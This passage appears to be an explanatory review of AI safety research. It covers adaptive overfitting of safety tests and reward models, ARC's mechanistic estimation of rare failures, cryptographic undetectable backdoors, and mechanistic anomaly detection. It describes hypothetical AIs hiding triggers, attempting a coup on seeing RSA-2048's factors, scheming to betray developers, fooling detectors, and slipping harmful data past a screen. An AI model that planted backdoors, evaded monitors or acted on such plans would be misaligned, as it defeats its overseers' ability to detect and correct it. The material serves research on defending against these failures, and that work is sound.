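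A better estimator for the same sketch would not raise this limit much. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) showed that about ℓ² queries are enough to construct a badly biased input against any estimator that answers the queries correctly, even one the attacker knows nothing about.

Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, extended the quadratic limit to every fixed linear sketch that estimates the length of a vector, if the vector has more than 40 times as many coordinates as the sketch has measurements. The limit holds even if the defender knows the attack and changes the estimation rule after every query. The defender can't avoid giving away information, because accurate answers are correlated with the noise that the attacker adds to the queries. The attack needs fewer queries when the answers must be more accurate. Ignoring constants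 and logarithms, a sketch with 10,000 measurements can withstand up to about 100 million queries if the answers can be rough, but only about 10,000 if they must be accurate to 1%.

### Protecting the data with noise

The defence in the robust version of CountSketch comes from adaptive data analysis, the study of how to keep statistics valid when each question depends on earlier answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) considers an analyst who never sees the n data points. The analyst can only ask for the average of some function with values between 0 and 1, such as whether a submission gets a label right. The answer should be close to the average over the population from which the data came.

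Their defence uses differential privacy, a definition originally meant to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is differentially private if changing one data point makes any set of outputs at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny added probability. If ε is 0.01, that factor is about 1.01.

This prevents overfitting because replacing one data point with a fresh one from the same population before the analysis begins would barely change the probability that the analyst chooses any given query. The chosen query therefore can't fit the original point much better than the fresh one. On average, its value on the data is at most about e^ε times its value on new points.

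*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) emphasises two properties that make the argument cover any analyst, however devious. Nothing an analyst does with private answers can make them less private, and a series of private answers is still private, though the privacy weakens as the series gets longer.

The second property also explains why the number of safe queries grows as n². Changing one data point moves any average by at most 1/n, so by Pythagoras' theorem it moves a list of k averages by a total distance of at most √k/n. Noise hides this change if its standard deviation in each answer is several times √k/n. For a fixed acceptable level of noise, k can therefore grow in proportion to n².

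In the leaderboard example, reaching 56% takes 400 coin-flip lists without noise and about 2,000 with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With a million labels, the same noise raises the number of lists needed from 40,000 to about 16 million.

The amount of data needed also depends on the required accuracy. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) proved that about √k/α² data points are enough to answer k adaptive queries to within α. Answering them with exact averages takes about k/α², and queries fixed in advance need only log(k)/α². The table shows how many queries these formulas allow for α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

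| Data points | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, exact averages | Adaptive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁴³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁴³⁴³ | 10,000 | 100 million |

For an accuracy of 0.01, the formula for noisy answers would allow only about one query with 10,000 data points and about 10,000 queries with a million data points.

### Why n² is hard to beat

Steinke and Ullman (2014) proved in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* that no efficient method can, in general, accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries from a sample of n data points. Their attacker uses the answers to work out which data points are in the sample, then asks a query for which those points are unrepresentative. The technique comes from watermarking, where a film company gives each customer a slightly different copy so that it can trace pirated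 ones. In the attack, the data points in the sample correspond to the pirates, and the answers correspond to the pirated copies.

The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. If each data point has about n² yes-or-no features, the result holds without that assumption, even against a defender with unlimited computing power. With fewer features, such a defender can answer many more queries. A method by Dwork and colleagues answers nearly exponentially many, but its running time is exponential in the number of features.

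Steinke and Ullman's attacker also knows the population that the data came from, and so would have little reason to ask about it. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this advantage and still obtains a hardness result, but it assumes that public-key cryptography exists, which is a stronger assumption than Steinke and Ullman's. The limit also depends on requiring the estimator to handle every possible population. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) describes an efficient method for populations that are sufficiently spread out relative to a known starting distribution. The number of data points it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

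Even in the general case, researchers don't know exactly how much data is needed. The bounds listed in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) leave a gap of up to a factor of 1/α, which is ten when α is 0.1.

### Safety tests

A reused safety test is the closest match to the leaderboard. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that search for training methods that improve a model's scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers then checked the best method with a separate behavioural audit, and the model was still safer. That is good evidence as long as the audit's results don't guide the search, since the audit would then have the same problem as the leaderboard.

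People who reuse a test usually overfit to it far less than in the worst case. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting, typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy, although Dwork and colleagues had written in 2014 that these competitions frequently showed significant overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who only check whether a submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. An automated search that combines hundreds of tiny gains would behave more like the coin-flip attacker, so the record of human contestants may be a poor guide to how much it would overfit.

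Adding noise to a safety test's scores would slow such a search, but several conditions of the theorems would probably not hold:

- **Independent data.** Safety tests often contain many variations on a few scenarios. If 10,000 prompts come from 100 templates, they may be worth little more than 100 independent data points. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that researchers understand much less about adaptive queries when data points are correlated.
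- **The right population.** The theorems guarantee accuracy only for the population that supplied the test prompts, and users may send different prompts.
- **Secret data.** The analyst must learn about the data only through the noisy answers. Developers can often read the prompts, and a model may have seen them in training.
- **Tolerable errors.** A margin of 1 percentage point is fine for a leaderboard but useless for deciding whether a model fails once in a thousand uses or once in a million.

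The limit on queries also applies to the combined queries of everyone who uses the same test and might share results. Ten teams with 1,000 queries each can do as much damage as one team with 10,000.

### Reward models and data screens

A training run with 1,000 steps and 1,000 responses per step uses a reward model to score a million responses, and each step depends on the earlier scores. The policy therefore has many chances to learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which contributes to overoptimization. The defence suits reward models less well than it suits tests, because a reward model scores each response individually, while a test reports an average over hidden data.

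Developers could train a reward model with differential privacy, so that no single human comparison affected its scores much. This would not remove errors that many comparisons share, such as a consistent preference for longer answers. Noise in the scores would hide small errors for a while, but training averages over many responses and would still find a large, consistent error.

Retraining the reward model during the run changes the estimator between queries, but Cohen and Stemmer's result suggests this helps only to a limited extent. They interpret one version of their attack as modeling a system that keeps refitting its predictor to new inputs but never changes how it compresses them. A developer who retrains only the last layer of a reward model does something similar. If the earlier layers have discarded the difference between a good response and a bad one, no new last layer can recover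 it. The theorem covers only linear compression, so it doesn't establish how many scores a neural reward model could safely give.

Adversaries can also repeatedly probe data screens, which check training examples for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that a model allowed to practise against such a screen eventually got harmful training data past it.

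Random noise can weaken a screen that accepts or rejects single examples. If the screen wrongly accepts a harmful example 10% of the time, and decides independently on each attempt, someone who submits it 22 times has a 90% chance of getting it through. Giving the same verdict every time prevents this, but doesn't stop someone from submitting slightly altered versions. Developers could also keep a second screen that nobody can practise against, but harmful examples that both screens miss would still get through.

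## Estimating from a model's internals when the model may be built to mislead

Some failures may be too rare to show up in any test, however well developers protect it. ARC hopes to calculate the probability of such failures from a model's weights, without waiting for one to happen, and then train the model to lower that probability.

### A failure rate to train against

The plan needs a catastrophe detector, a program that takes a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests building one from a group of language models that investigate each output at length. A search then looks for an input distribution that makes catastrophes as common as possible, while training adjusts the model to make them rarer. A capable model might learn to fool the detector, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

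Sampling can't measure how often catastrophes happen if they are very rare, but knowing the model's structure might help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one output in a million, and the three are independent. The rate is then one in 10¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

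Training against this estimate could make the independence assumption less accurate, as with activation extrapolation. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Training selects models with low estimates, so the estimator has to be accurate for those models, and accuracy on most other models doesn't guarantee that.

### Counting prime factors

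A mechanistic estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, and this rule also applies to a model's parts. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume they are correlated in general. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

In June 2026, ARC illustrated the idea by asking how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has two, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. The task is to estimate the average of λ.

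A sampling estimator adds up the values of λ for m random numbers and divides the total by m. The mechanistic estimator starts from the default assumption that λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its first estimate is 0. It can check the same m numbers, but it still counts every unchecked number as 0, so it divides the same total by 2³⁰ instead of m.

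Suppose 5,100 of 10,000 random numbers have an even number of factors and 4,900 have an odd number. The total is 200, so the sampling estimate is 0.02 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.0000002. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, so the mechanistic estimate has an error of about that size. The standard error of the sampling estimate is 0.01, about 300 times larger.

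The mechanistic estimator is also harder to mislead with hand-picked examples. Supplying 10,000 numbers that all have an even number of factors raises the sampling estimate to 1, but the mechanistic estimate only to 0.00001. But if λ really were +1 everywhere, the sampling estimate would be right and the mechanistic one badly wrong. ARC answers that a pattern like this always has a reason, which somebody could give the estimator as advice.

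#### What the Riemann hypothesis adds

According to ARC's post, mathematicians had already proved that the average of λ tends to zero, and the independence of its values would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The computer-checked proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude has since established the hypothesis, but the hypothesis implies less than independence. It is equivalent to the statement that, for every δ > 0,

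|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ c × N^(1/2 + δ),

where c depends on δ but not on N. The total therefore grows hardly faster than a total of N coin flips would. This supports the mechanistic estimate when someone checks the numbers from 1 to m in order, because it also bounds the total of the numbers left over. It gives no bound for what is left over when someone chooses which numbers to check by their values.

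The values cannot be fully independent, since λ(6) must equal λ(2) × λ(3). The Riemann hypothesis is also not known to imply that neighbouring values such as λ(i) and λ(i + 1) are uncorrelated. That claim is part of a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla, and an estimator that multiplied neighbouring values would need that conjecture too.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's main conjecture is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, provided it gets a suitable explanation of the network. In a first version of this matching sampling principle, every network design has an estimator G, and every set of weights θ has an explanation π that is not much longer than θ itself. For any tolerance ε, G has to meet three conditions:

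- It takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² samples.
- It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, G gets the time of 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring G to be accurate on average over random contexts. An explanation the size of the network is too short to list an answer for every context. But the guarantee then holds only on average over questions, and ARC limits it to questions nobody selected adversarially.

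A small example shows why ARC aims to match sampling and doesn't promise to beat it by much. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, but its output, 0 or 1, depends only on the first ten and follows no further pattern. The explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, which leaves 1,024 cases. With time for 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 cases and counts each of the others as 1/2. Its estimate of the average output is typically off by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. With time for all 1,024 cases, the estimate is exact, while sampling is still off by about 1.6 points.

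### Cumulant propagation

Random weights contain no planned structure, so the explanation for a random network can be empty. ARC's best results are for this case and use cumulant propagation, the method from the 2022 paper on heuristic estimators. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution, which has zero for all of them.

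The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. For example, a small circuit might take two independent inputs, X and Y, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. It computes X + Y and X, squares both, subtracts X² from (X + Y)², and squares the result.

1. X + Y has variance 2, X has variance 1, and their covariance is 1.
2. The two squares have means 2 and 1. For normal variables with mean 0, the variance of a square is twice the squared variance, which gives 8 and 2. The covariance of the squares is twice the squared covariance, which gives 2.
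3. The difference between the squares has mean 2 − 1 = 1 and variance 8 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 6.
4. The mean of a squared variable is its squared mean plus its variance, so the output averages 1 + 6 = 7.

This is the exact answer. An estimator that tracked only means would give 0, because X + Y and X both average 0. One that tracked variances but treated the two squares as independent would give 11.

If the last step cubed the difference instead of squaring it, means and variances would no longer be enough to calculate the average output. They give 1 + 3 × 6 = 19, but the true average is 51. The missing 32 is the third-order cumulant of the difference.

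Tracking every cumulant in a large network would take far too long, so the method drops those above some order K. This works for wide random networks because each neuron adds up many small contributions, and such sums are close to normally distributed. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of layered network. They found that the mean squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer. They also proved that, at a fixed depth and when the required accuracy is high enough, their fastest version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

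Covariances between different neurons shrink as a random network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance does not, so the algorithm has to handle more exactly the terms that involve the same neuron twice. Without this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

### Results on random networks

In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width, so a deeper network would have to be wider to give the same accuracy.

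The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold, using about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of about two in a million, their error was below 30%, while sampling did worse than always guessing zero. Their method remained the best of those they tried down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

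These figures count arithmetic operations. In the current code, most of the running time goes to operations that make up a small part of the count.

ARC and the competition company AIcrowd have since held a public contest on the same problem. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* explains that entrants receive the weights of a random network and a computing budget, and predict the average activation of every hidden neuron. They may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and Phase 2 used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep. The budget in each phase allowed roughly 65,000 runs of the network. If the conjecture about depth is right, cumulant propagation should work much better on the Phase 2 networks, because their ratio of depth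 to width is one-eighth as large.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that took three quarters of its estimate from a propagation method and one quarter from sampling. The entry's error on the 100 public networks was about 25% below the baseline. Such a blend helps when the two methods' errors are unrelated. For example, if sampling has three times the squared error of propagation, this blend's squared error is 25% lower than that of propagation alone. Because the blend uses sampling, it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense, so it wouldn't necessarily be safe to train against.

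*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's post, reports that a final rescoring removed the contest's two leading entries, whose errors had been smaller than any published technique could explain. Nearly all the other scores stayed the same.

### When training or an adversary picks the weights

The guarantee for cumulant propagation holds only on average over random weights. Training selects weights for their effects, so it can create structure extremely unlikely to arise by chance, including structure that the estimator does not account for.

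Suppose a failure requires three features, A, B and C, each present on half of all inputs. The weights make C present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent. Any two of the features are independent, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances gives an estimate of 1/8 for the share of inputs with all three. The true share is 1/4, because C is always present when A and B are. If the failure requires ten separate groups of this kind, the estimate is about one in a billion and the true probability is about one in a million.

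Tracking third-order cumulants would correct this case, but the same trick works with groups of four or more neurons. The number of cumulants also rises steeply with their order. A thousand neurons form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples.

#### Hiding a program's purpose

Someone who designs a network can use cryptography to hide its structure. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same length give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. ARC reports that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible.

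A program can be written to behave well unless its input, after passing through a hard-to-reverse function, matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the ordinary code can see this check, even if they can't work out which input would pass it. Obfuscating the code hides the check as well. Cryptographers have proved that if two programs differ on a single input, telling their obfuscated versions apart is as hard as finding that input. A neural network is also a program, so its weights could in principle hide a trigger in the same way.

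*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes two more direct attacks. One adds a check for a digital signature to any classifier. Whoever holds the secret key can sign an input by changing it slightly, and the classifier then gives the answer they want. People who can only query the classifier have practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor, although someone who read the code might spot the check.

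The other attack applies only to certain simple networks that start from random weights. The attacker draws those weights from a specially prepared distribution and then trains the network in the normal way. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly produced network, even with access to all the weights and training data.

An efficient estimator working from finished weights must estimate nearly the same failure rates for networks with and without backdoors. If it usually gave higher estimates for networks with backdoors, its output would be an efficient test for backdoors, and no such test exists. Sampling would reveal any large difference in the actual failure rates, so this limit applies to failures too rare to sample, which are the ones ARC wants to estimate.

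#### When a defence is possible

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), ARC studied a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function and a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and builds a new function that differs from the original at the trigger but agrees with it almost everywhere else. The defender gets the new function and one input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger or a random one.

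The defender can win if the function belongs to a class that is easy to learn. It labels random inputs with the suspect function and fits a new function to them. Those inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the new function will usually give the original answer on the trigger, and its disagreement with the suspect function reveals the trigger. For decision trees, defence can be easier than learning. But for general circuits, the paper proves that if obfuscation exists, an attacker can use it to defeat every efficient defender, even without choosing the trigger.

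This rules out an efficient method that finds rare failures in every finished network, whoever built it, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces obfuscated networks.

### Watching the network being built

Obfuscation hides a program's origin from people who see only the finished version, so ARC proposes to watch all of training. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a training algorithm turns a random seed into weights. A second algorithm gets the same seed and writes the explanation in about the same time. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

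ARC calls the recorded structure advice, and it can include facts that nobody could recover from the weights. Suppose the training algorithm draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average output will be nearly five standard deviations above the mean for random networks, only because of the search. The second algorithm has access to the search and can record it, but it can't give the estimator a short proof.

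ARC is therefore willing to let the estimator trust advice that it can't check. If the advice had to be verifiable, the estimator would need more time by a factor of roughly the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical for large models. Trusting the advice makes the record of training essential. In the attack on random starting weights, training itself looks normal, so a record that began after the attacker had drawn those weights would miss the backdoor. A developer who builds on an old model may have no record of its early training.

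ARC has made partial progress on one kind of trained network, a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the second layer. Cumulant propagation can fail on such a network because the largest cumulants may be of high order. ARC describes the network as a polynomial and supplies tables of its coefficients as advice. The average output is an infinite sum over combinations of these tables. In 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for other networks.

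Since returning to lead ARC in 2026, its founder, Paul Christiano, has described a family of estimators, Gₘ(X | π), where m is the computing budget and π is the advice given to the estimator. In the circuit where only ten bits matter, π would contain that fact, and m would determine how many of the 1,024 cases the estimator could check. Christiano hopes that a structured model with a trillion parameters has a single explanation of about the same size that can help answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

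### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he doubted that the plan could work. His objections concern what an estimator could detect and what an explanation would have to include.

#### Probabilities lost in the noise

In Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. It then attempts a coup. Developers don't know the factors, so they can't include them in the training data. A random number of the right length has about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of being one of the factors. Even a perfect estimate of this risk would be so small that errors elsewhere would outweigh it, and training would have no noticeable effect on the AI's plan.

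Matolcsi adds that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need more sophisticated methods. He also doubts that anyone could estimate how often ten random words would lead a chatbot to end a long reply with a death threat, because the reply could arrive at the threat in so many ways. When he wrote, ARC's main method for rare outputs was doing worse than importance sampling. The 2026 results are much better, but they concern the far easier question of a simple threshold in a random network.

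Christiano's (2026) remarks in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* suggest a partial answer. Developers could consider one situation at a time, for instance by estimating how likely an investigation of a particular incident is to find something terribly wrong. Christiano expects that estimate to jump when a model starts trying to take over. If the factors of RSA-2048 would trigger a coup, the probability of one is no longer tiny once they appear in an input. This would catch the AI in the act but would not remove the plan during training. Christiano also acknowledges that it could miss a takeover that no investigation would uncover.

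#### Facts with no explanation inside the model

A language model that reads "Barack" will often predict "Obama". The reason lies in American history, and no analysis of the model's weights could derive it. Matolcsi saw a danger that if an explanation can include such facts without deriving them, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to", which a deceptive model could make look true.

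He also worried about wasted effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search for explanations that was meant to derive everything could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's laws before it reached anything about deception.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its view and now wants to explain every learned structure in a computation, taking only facts about the outside world from data. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, without playing any games. When the estimator needs facts from data, simple ones are preferable. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano thinks ARC no longer needs to decide in advance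 what deserves an explanation, because the advice would cover the structure and a larger computing budget would fill in the remaining detail. He admits this makes the plan look more ambitious.

Facts about the outside world can still make an estimate badly wrong. Matolcsi imagines a model that fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, where each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. As Matolcsi describes it, ARC holds that the estimator needs to account for such a correlation only if the model has learned it. That might be enough to catch a scheming model, but it would not give developers an accurate failure rate. Learning about prompts from samples also seems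 less safe when some users choose prompts to cause failures.

### Detecting success for the wrong reason

ARC also hopes to use explanations to check individual outputs, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to the earlier example of the diamond in the vault. If developers could explain why the cameras show the diamond in ordinary cases, they could flag any case where the same footage has a different cause, such as tampering.

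The main worry in Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) is false alarms. An AI guarding a diamond might defeat a robber's swarm of tiny robots with a swarm of its own. The diamond would be safe, but for a reason absent from the training examples. Matolcsi suspects that even a new type of drill could set off an alarm, though colleagues at ARC expected alarms only in stranger cases. Broadening the definition of a usual reason would cause missed detections instead. A scheming AI that behaved well in training to gain power might later betray its developers for the same reason, so its betrayal would not count as an anomaly.

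ARC has considered a test based on how easily tampering is disrupted. If an AI tampers with two cameras, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. Removing half of an honest AI's actions might lead to a theft, but the two cameras would still agree. The test fails if a robber is tampering with the cameras and an honest AI is defending them. Removing half of the AI's actions then leaves one camera unprotected, so the cameras disagree and the AI appears to have tampered.

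In its June 2026 post, ARC largely concedes the point about vagueness. Nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes a looser version, in which detectors compare a model's internal features in testing with those in training. These detectors work well on some tasks, but they measure how unusual the features are and don't explain why the model succeeds, so something new but harmless could presumably still trigger them.

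### Parts with no worked example

The step from training to advice is the largest gap. ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and giving it to an estimator, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. ARC's test collection, AlgZoo, includes a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

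Training against a mechanistic estimate has been tried only at a very small scale. Wu and colleagues trained a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random one sixteen neurons wide, using estimates of the average loss instead of samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as training made the weights less random. Nothing in the trial rewarded the network for misleading the estimator, so the trial doesn't show whether the estimates would stay accurate if something did.

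A commenter asked Christiano why a model that learns to game behavioural tests wouldn't also learn to game the explanations. He answered that two models that behave the same in training always get the same behavioural score, whereas a mechanistic score could also depend on what they would do outside training. ARC would still have to check its methods against a model trying to get a good score, and it has no method ready for doing so.

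ARC has also spent little time on inputs from the real world or on defining the behaviour it would reward. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi puts the chance at roughly zero. Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

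## Guarantees that hold under selection

Nobody can yet prove that ARC's estimates would stay accurate once training optimized against them. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved guarantees that hold under selection, but each covers only certain kinds of selector and requires extra data, extra computing power or some loss of usefulness.

### Uniform bounds

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margins of error for the leaderboard, covers a whole list of k candidates at once. With n test cases, there is a 95% chance that no candidate's measured accuracy is off by more than

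√(ln(40k)/2n).

A developer can therefore study every score and test case before picking a candidate, and the bound still holds for that candidate. With 10,000 test cases, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one fixed candidate, 3.0 points for the worst of a million, and 19 points for the worst of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, so the last figure covers every candidate that fits in about 125 characters of code. A neural network takes far more bits to describe. Even for networks with a billion parameters of only one bit each, keeping the margin to 5 points for every possible network would take about 140 billion test cases.

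k counts everything the developer could have ended up with, which may be far more than the developer tested. A developer who saves 1,000 versions of a model before running the test has a k of 1,000 and a margin of 2.3 points. Because the coin-flip contestant used earlier scores to build the last submission, it could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists of answers. The margin for that many is 59 points, which is too wide to rule anything out.

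The bound also assumes that the test cases come from the distribution of interest, so it doesn't cover someone who chooses the inputs.

### Multiaccuracy and calibration

Multiaccuracy does cover selection of inputs, provided the selection rule belongs to a class that the developer fixed in advance. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, define it by the condition that every function c in the class satisfies

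|E[c(x)(Y(x) − f(x))]| ≤ a,

where E is the average over D and c takes values between −1 and 1. To apply this to a selector, let c(x) be 1 for the inputs that a rule selects and 0 for the others. If the rule selects a fraction p of inputs, the average in the formula is p times the mean error on the selected inputs, because the others contribute nothing. Dividing by p gives

|mean error on the selected inputs| ≤ a/p.

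With a = 0.001, the mean error on a selected 1% of inputs is at most 0.1. For a rule that selects one input in a million, the bound is 1,000, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1.

A developer can train such an estimator by repeatedly searching the class for a rule that correlates with the current errors, then shifting the estimates to remove the correlation. Each shift of size a lowers the mean squared error by at least a². If the quantity is yes-or-no and every estimate starts at 1/2, the process must end within 250,000 shifts when a is 0.001.

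The search, which learning theorists call weak agnostic learning, takes the most computation. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that learning a stronger property, multicalibration, is exactly as hard as weak agnostic learning. Multiaccuracy also needs a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking a finished estimator against a million rules to within 0.001 takes about 35 million labelled cases.

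#### Selection by the score itself

Best-of-n sampling selects responses by the grader's own scores, and a class of rules about inputs may not include such selection. The relevant property is calibration, meaning that cases scored v have an average true value of v. Halving every score in the optimizer's-curse example made the grader calibrated, so the winner's score no longer overstated its expected value. If the average calibration error is τ, the winner's expected value can differ from its score by at most nτ, because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely. With τ = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 for n = 100, but for n = 1,000 it is 1, which is too large to be useful.

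Casacuberta and colleagues found that multiaccuracy is surprisingly weak without calibration. Even when some rule in the class predicts a yes-or-no label correctly 75% of the time, a multiaccurate estimator can be so uninformative that nothing computed from its outputs beats guessing. If the best rule is right 80% of the time, the estimator's outputs, rounded to yes or no, are guaranteed to be right only 60% of the time. Adding calibration takes little extra work and raises that guarantee to 80%.

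#### Selection by a change of users

The class can also contain reweighting functions, which describe how much more common each input might become in use. If no input becomes more than C times as common, the mean error in use is at most Ca. This limit can be far lower than the earlier one, C times the average error, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in a. Suppose an estimator is always off by 0.1, equally often in each direction, and a is 0.001. If C is 10, the earlier limit is 1 and the new one is 0.01.

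*HappyMap* (2023) describes this use of multiaccuracy for target populations that nobody has sampled, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a version for a broader family of error measures. Both assume that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between inputs and true values stays the same. Both also assume that the actual change is close to one in the class. An attacker who searches for a single bad input makes a change that no reasonable class would include.

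### Errors that an estimator could have predicted

Heuristic estimators have to combine arguments, and in 2024 Christiano and colleagues tried to adapt multiaccuracy to these estimators. They began with what they call the principle of unpredictable errors: a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that the next argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

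One way to formalize this is iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of it, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the twenty-digit example, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5. At that point, the prediction of the estimate after the second digit should also be 90.5. The second digit turns out to be a 4, which lowers the estimate to 90, but the first digit gives no hint of that. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the error to be unpredictable from the estimator's guesses about other quantities too.

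An estimator might satisfy these conditions with the trick of recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current estimate. The conditions also concern the estimator's output on its own code, so they give little guidance about simple problems.

Iterated estimation would not stop cherry-picking, because it applies to an argument named in advance, such as the second digit, while an advocate chooses which digits to reveal after seeing their values. An estimator that counts every hidden digit as 4.5 can satisfy iterated estimation and still estimate 109.5 when the true sum is 78.

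#### Accuracy over a distribution

Christiano and colleagues then replaced the estimator's guess about its own error with the real average over a distribution D of problems. An estimator f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0,

where X is a predictor, such as a partial calculation of Y. This is equivalent to saying that adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce the mean squared error. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but it isn't c₁-accurate, and adding 2c₁ makes it perfect.

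Linear regression would combine any set of predictors accurately if somebody could calculate the coefficients. To find out whether that is feasible, the researchers considered the average product of n normal variables with mean 0. For four variables it is

s₁₂s₃₄ + s₁₃s₂₄ + s₁₄s₂₃,

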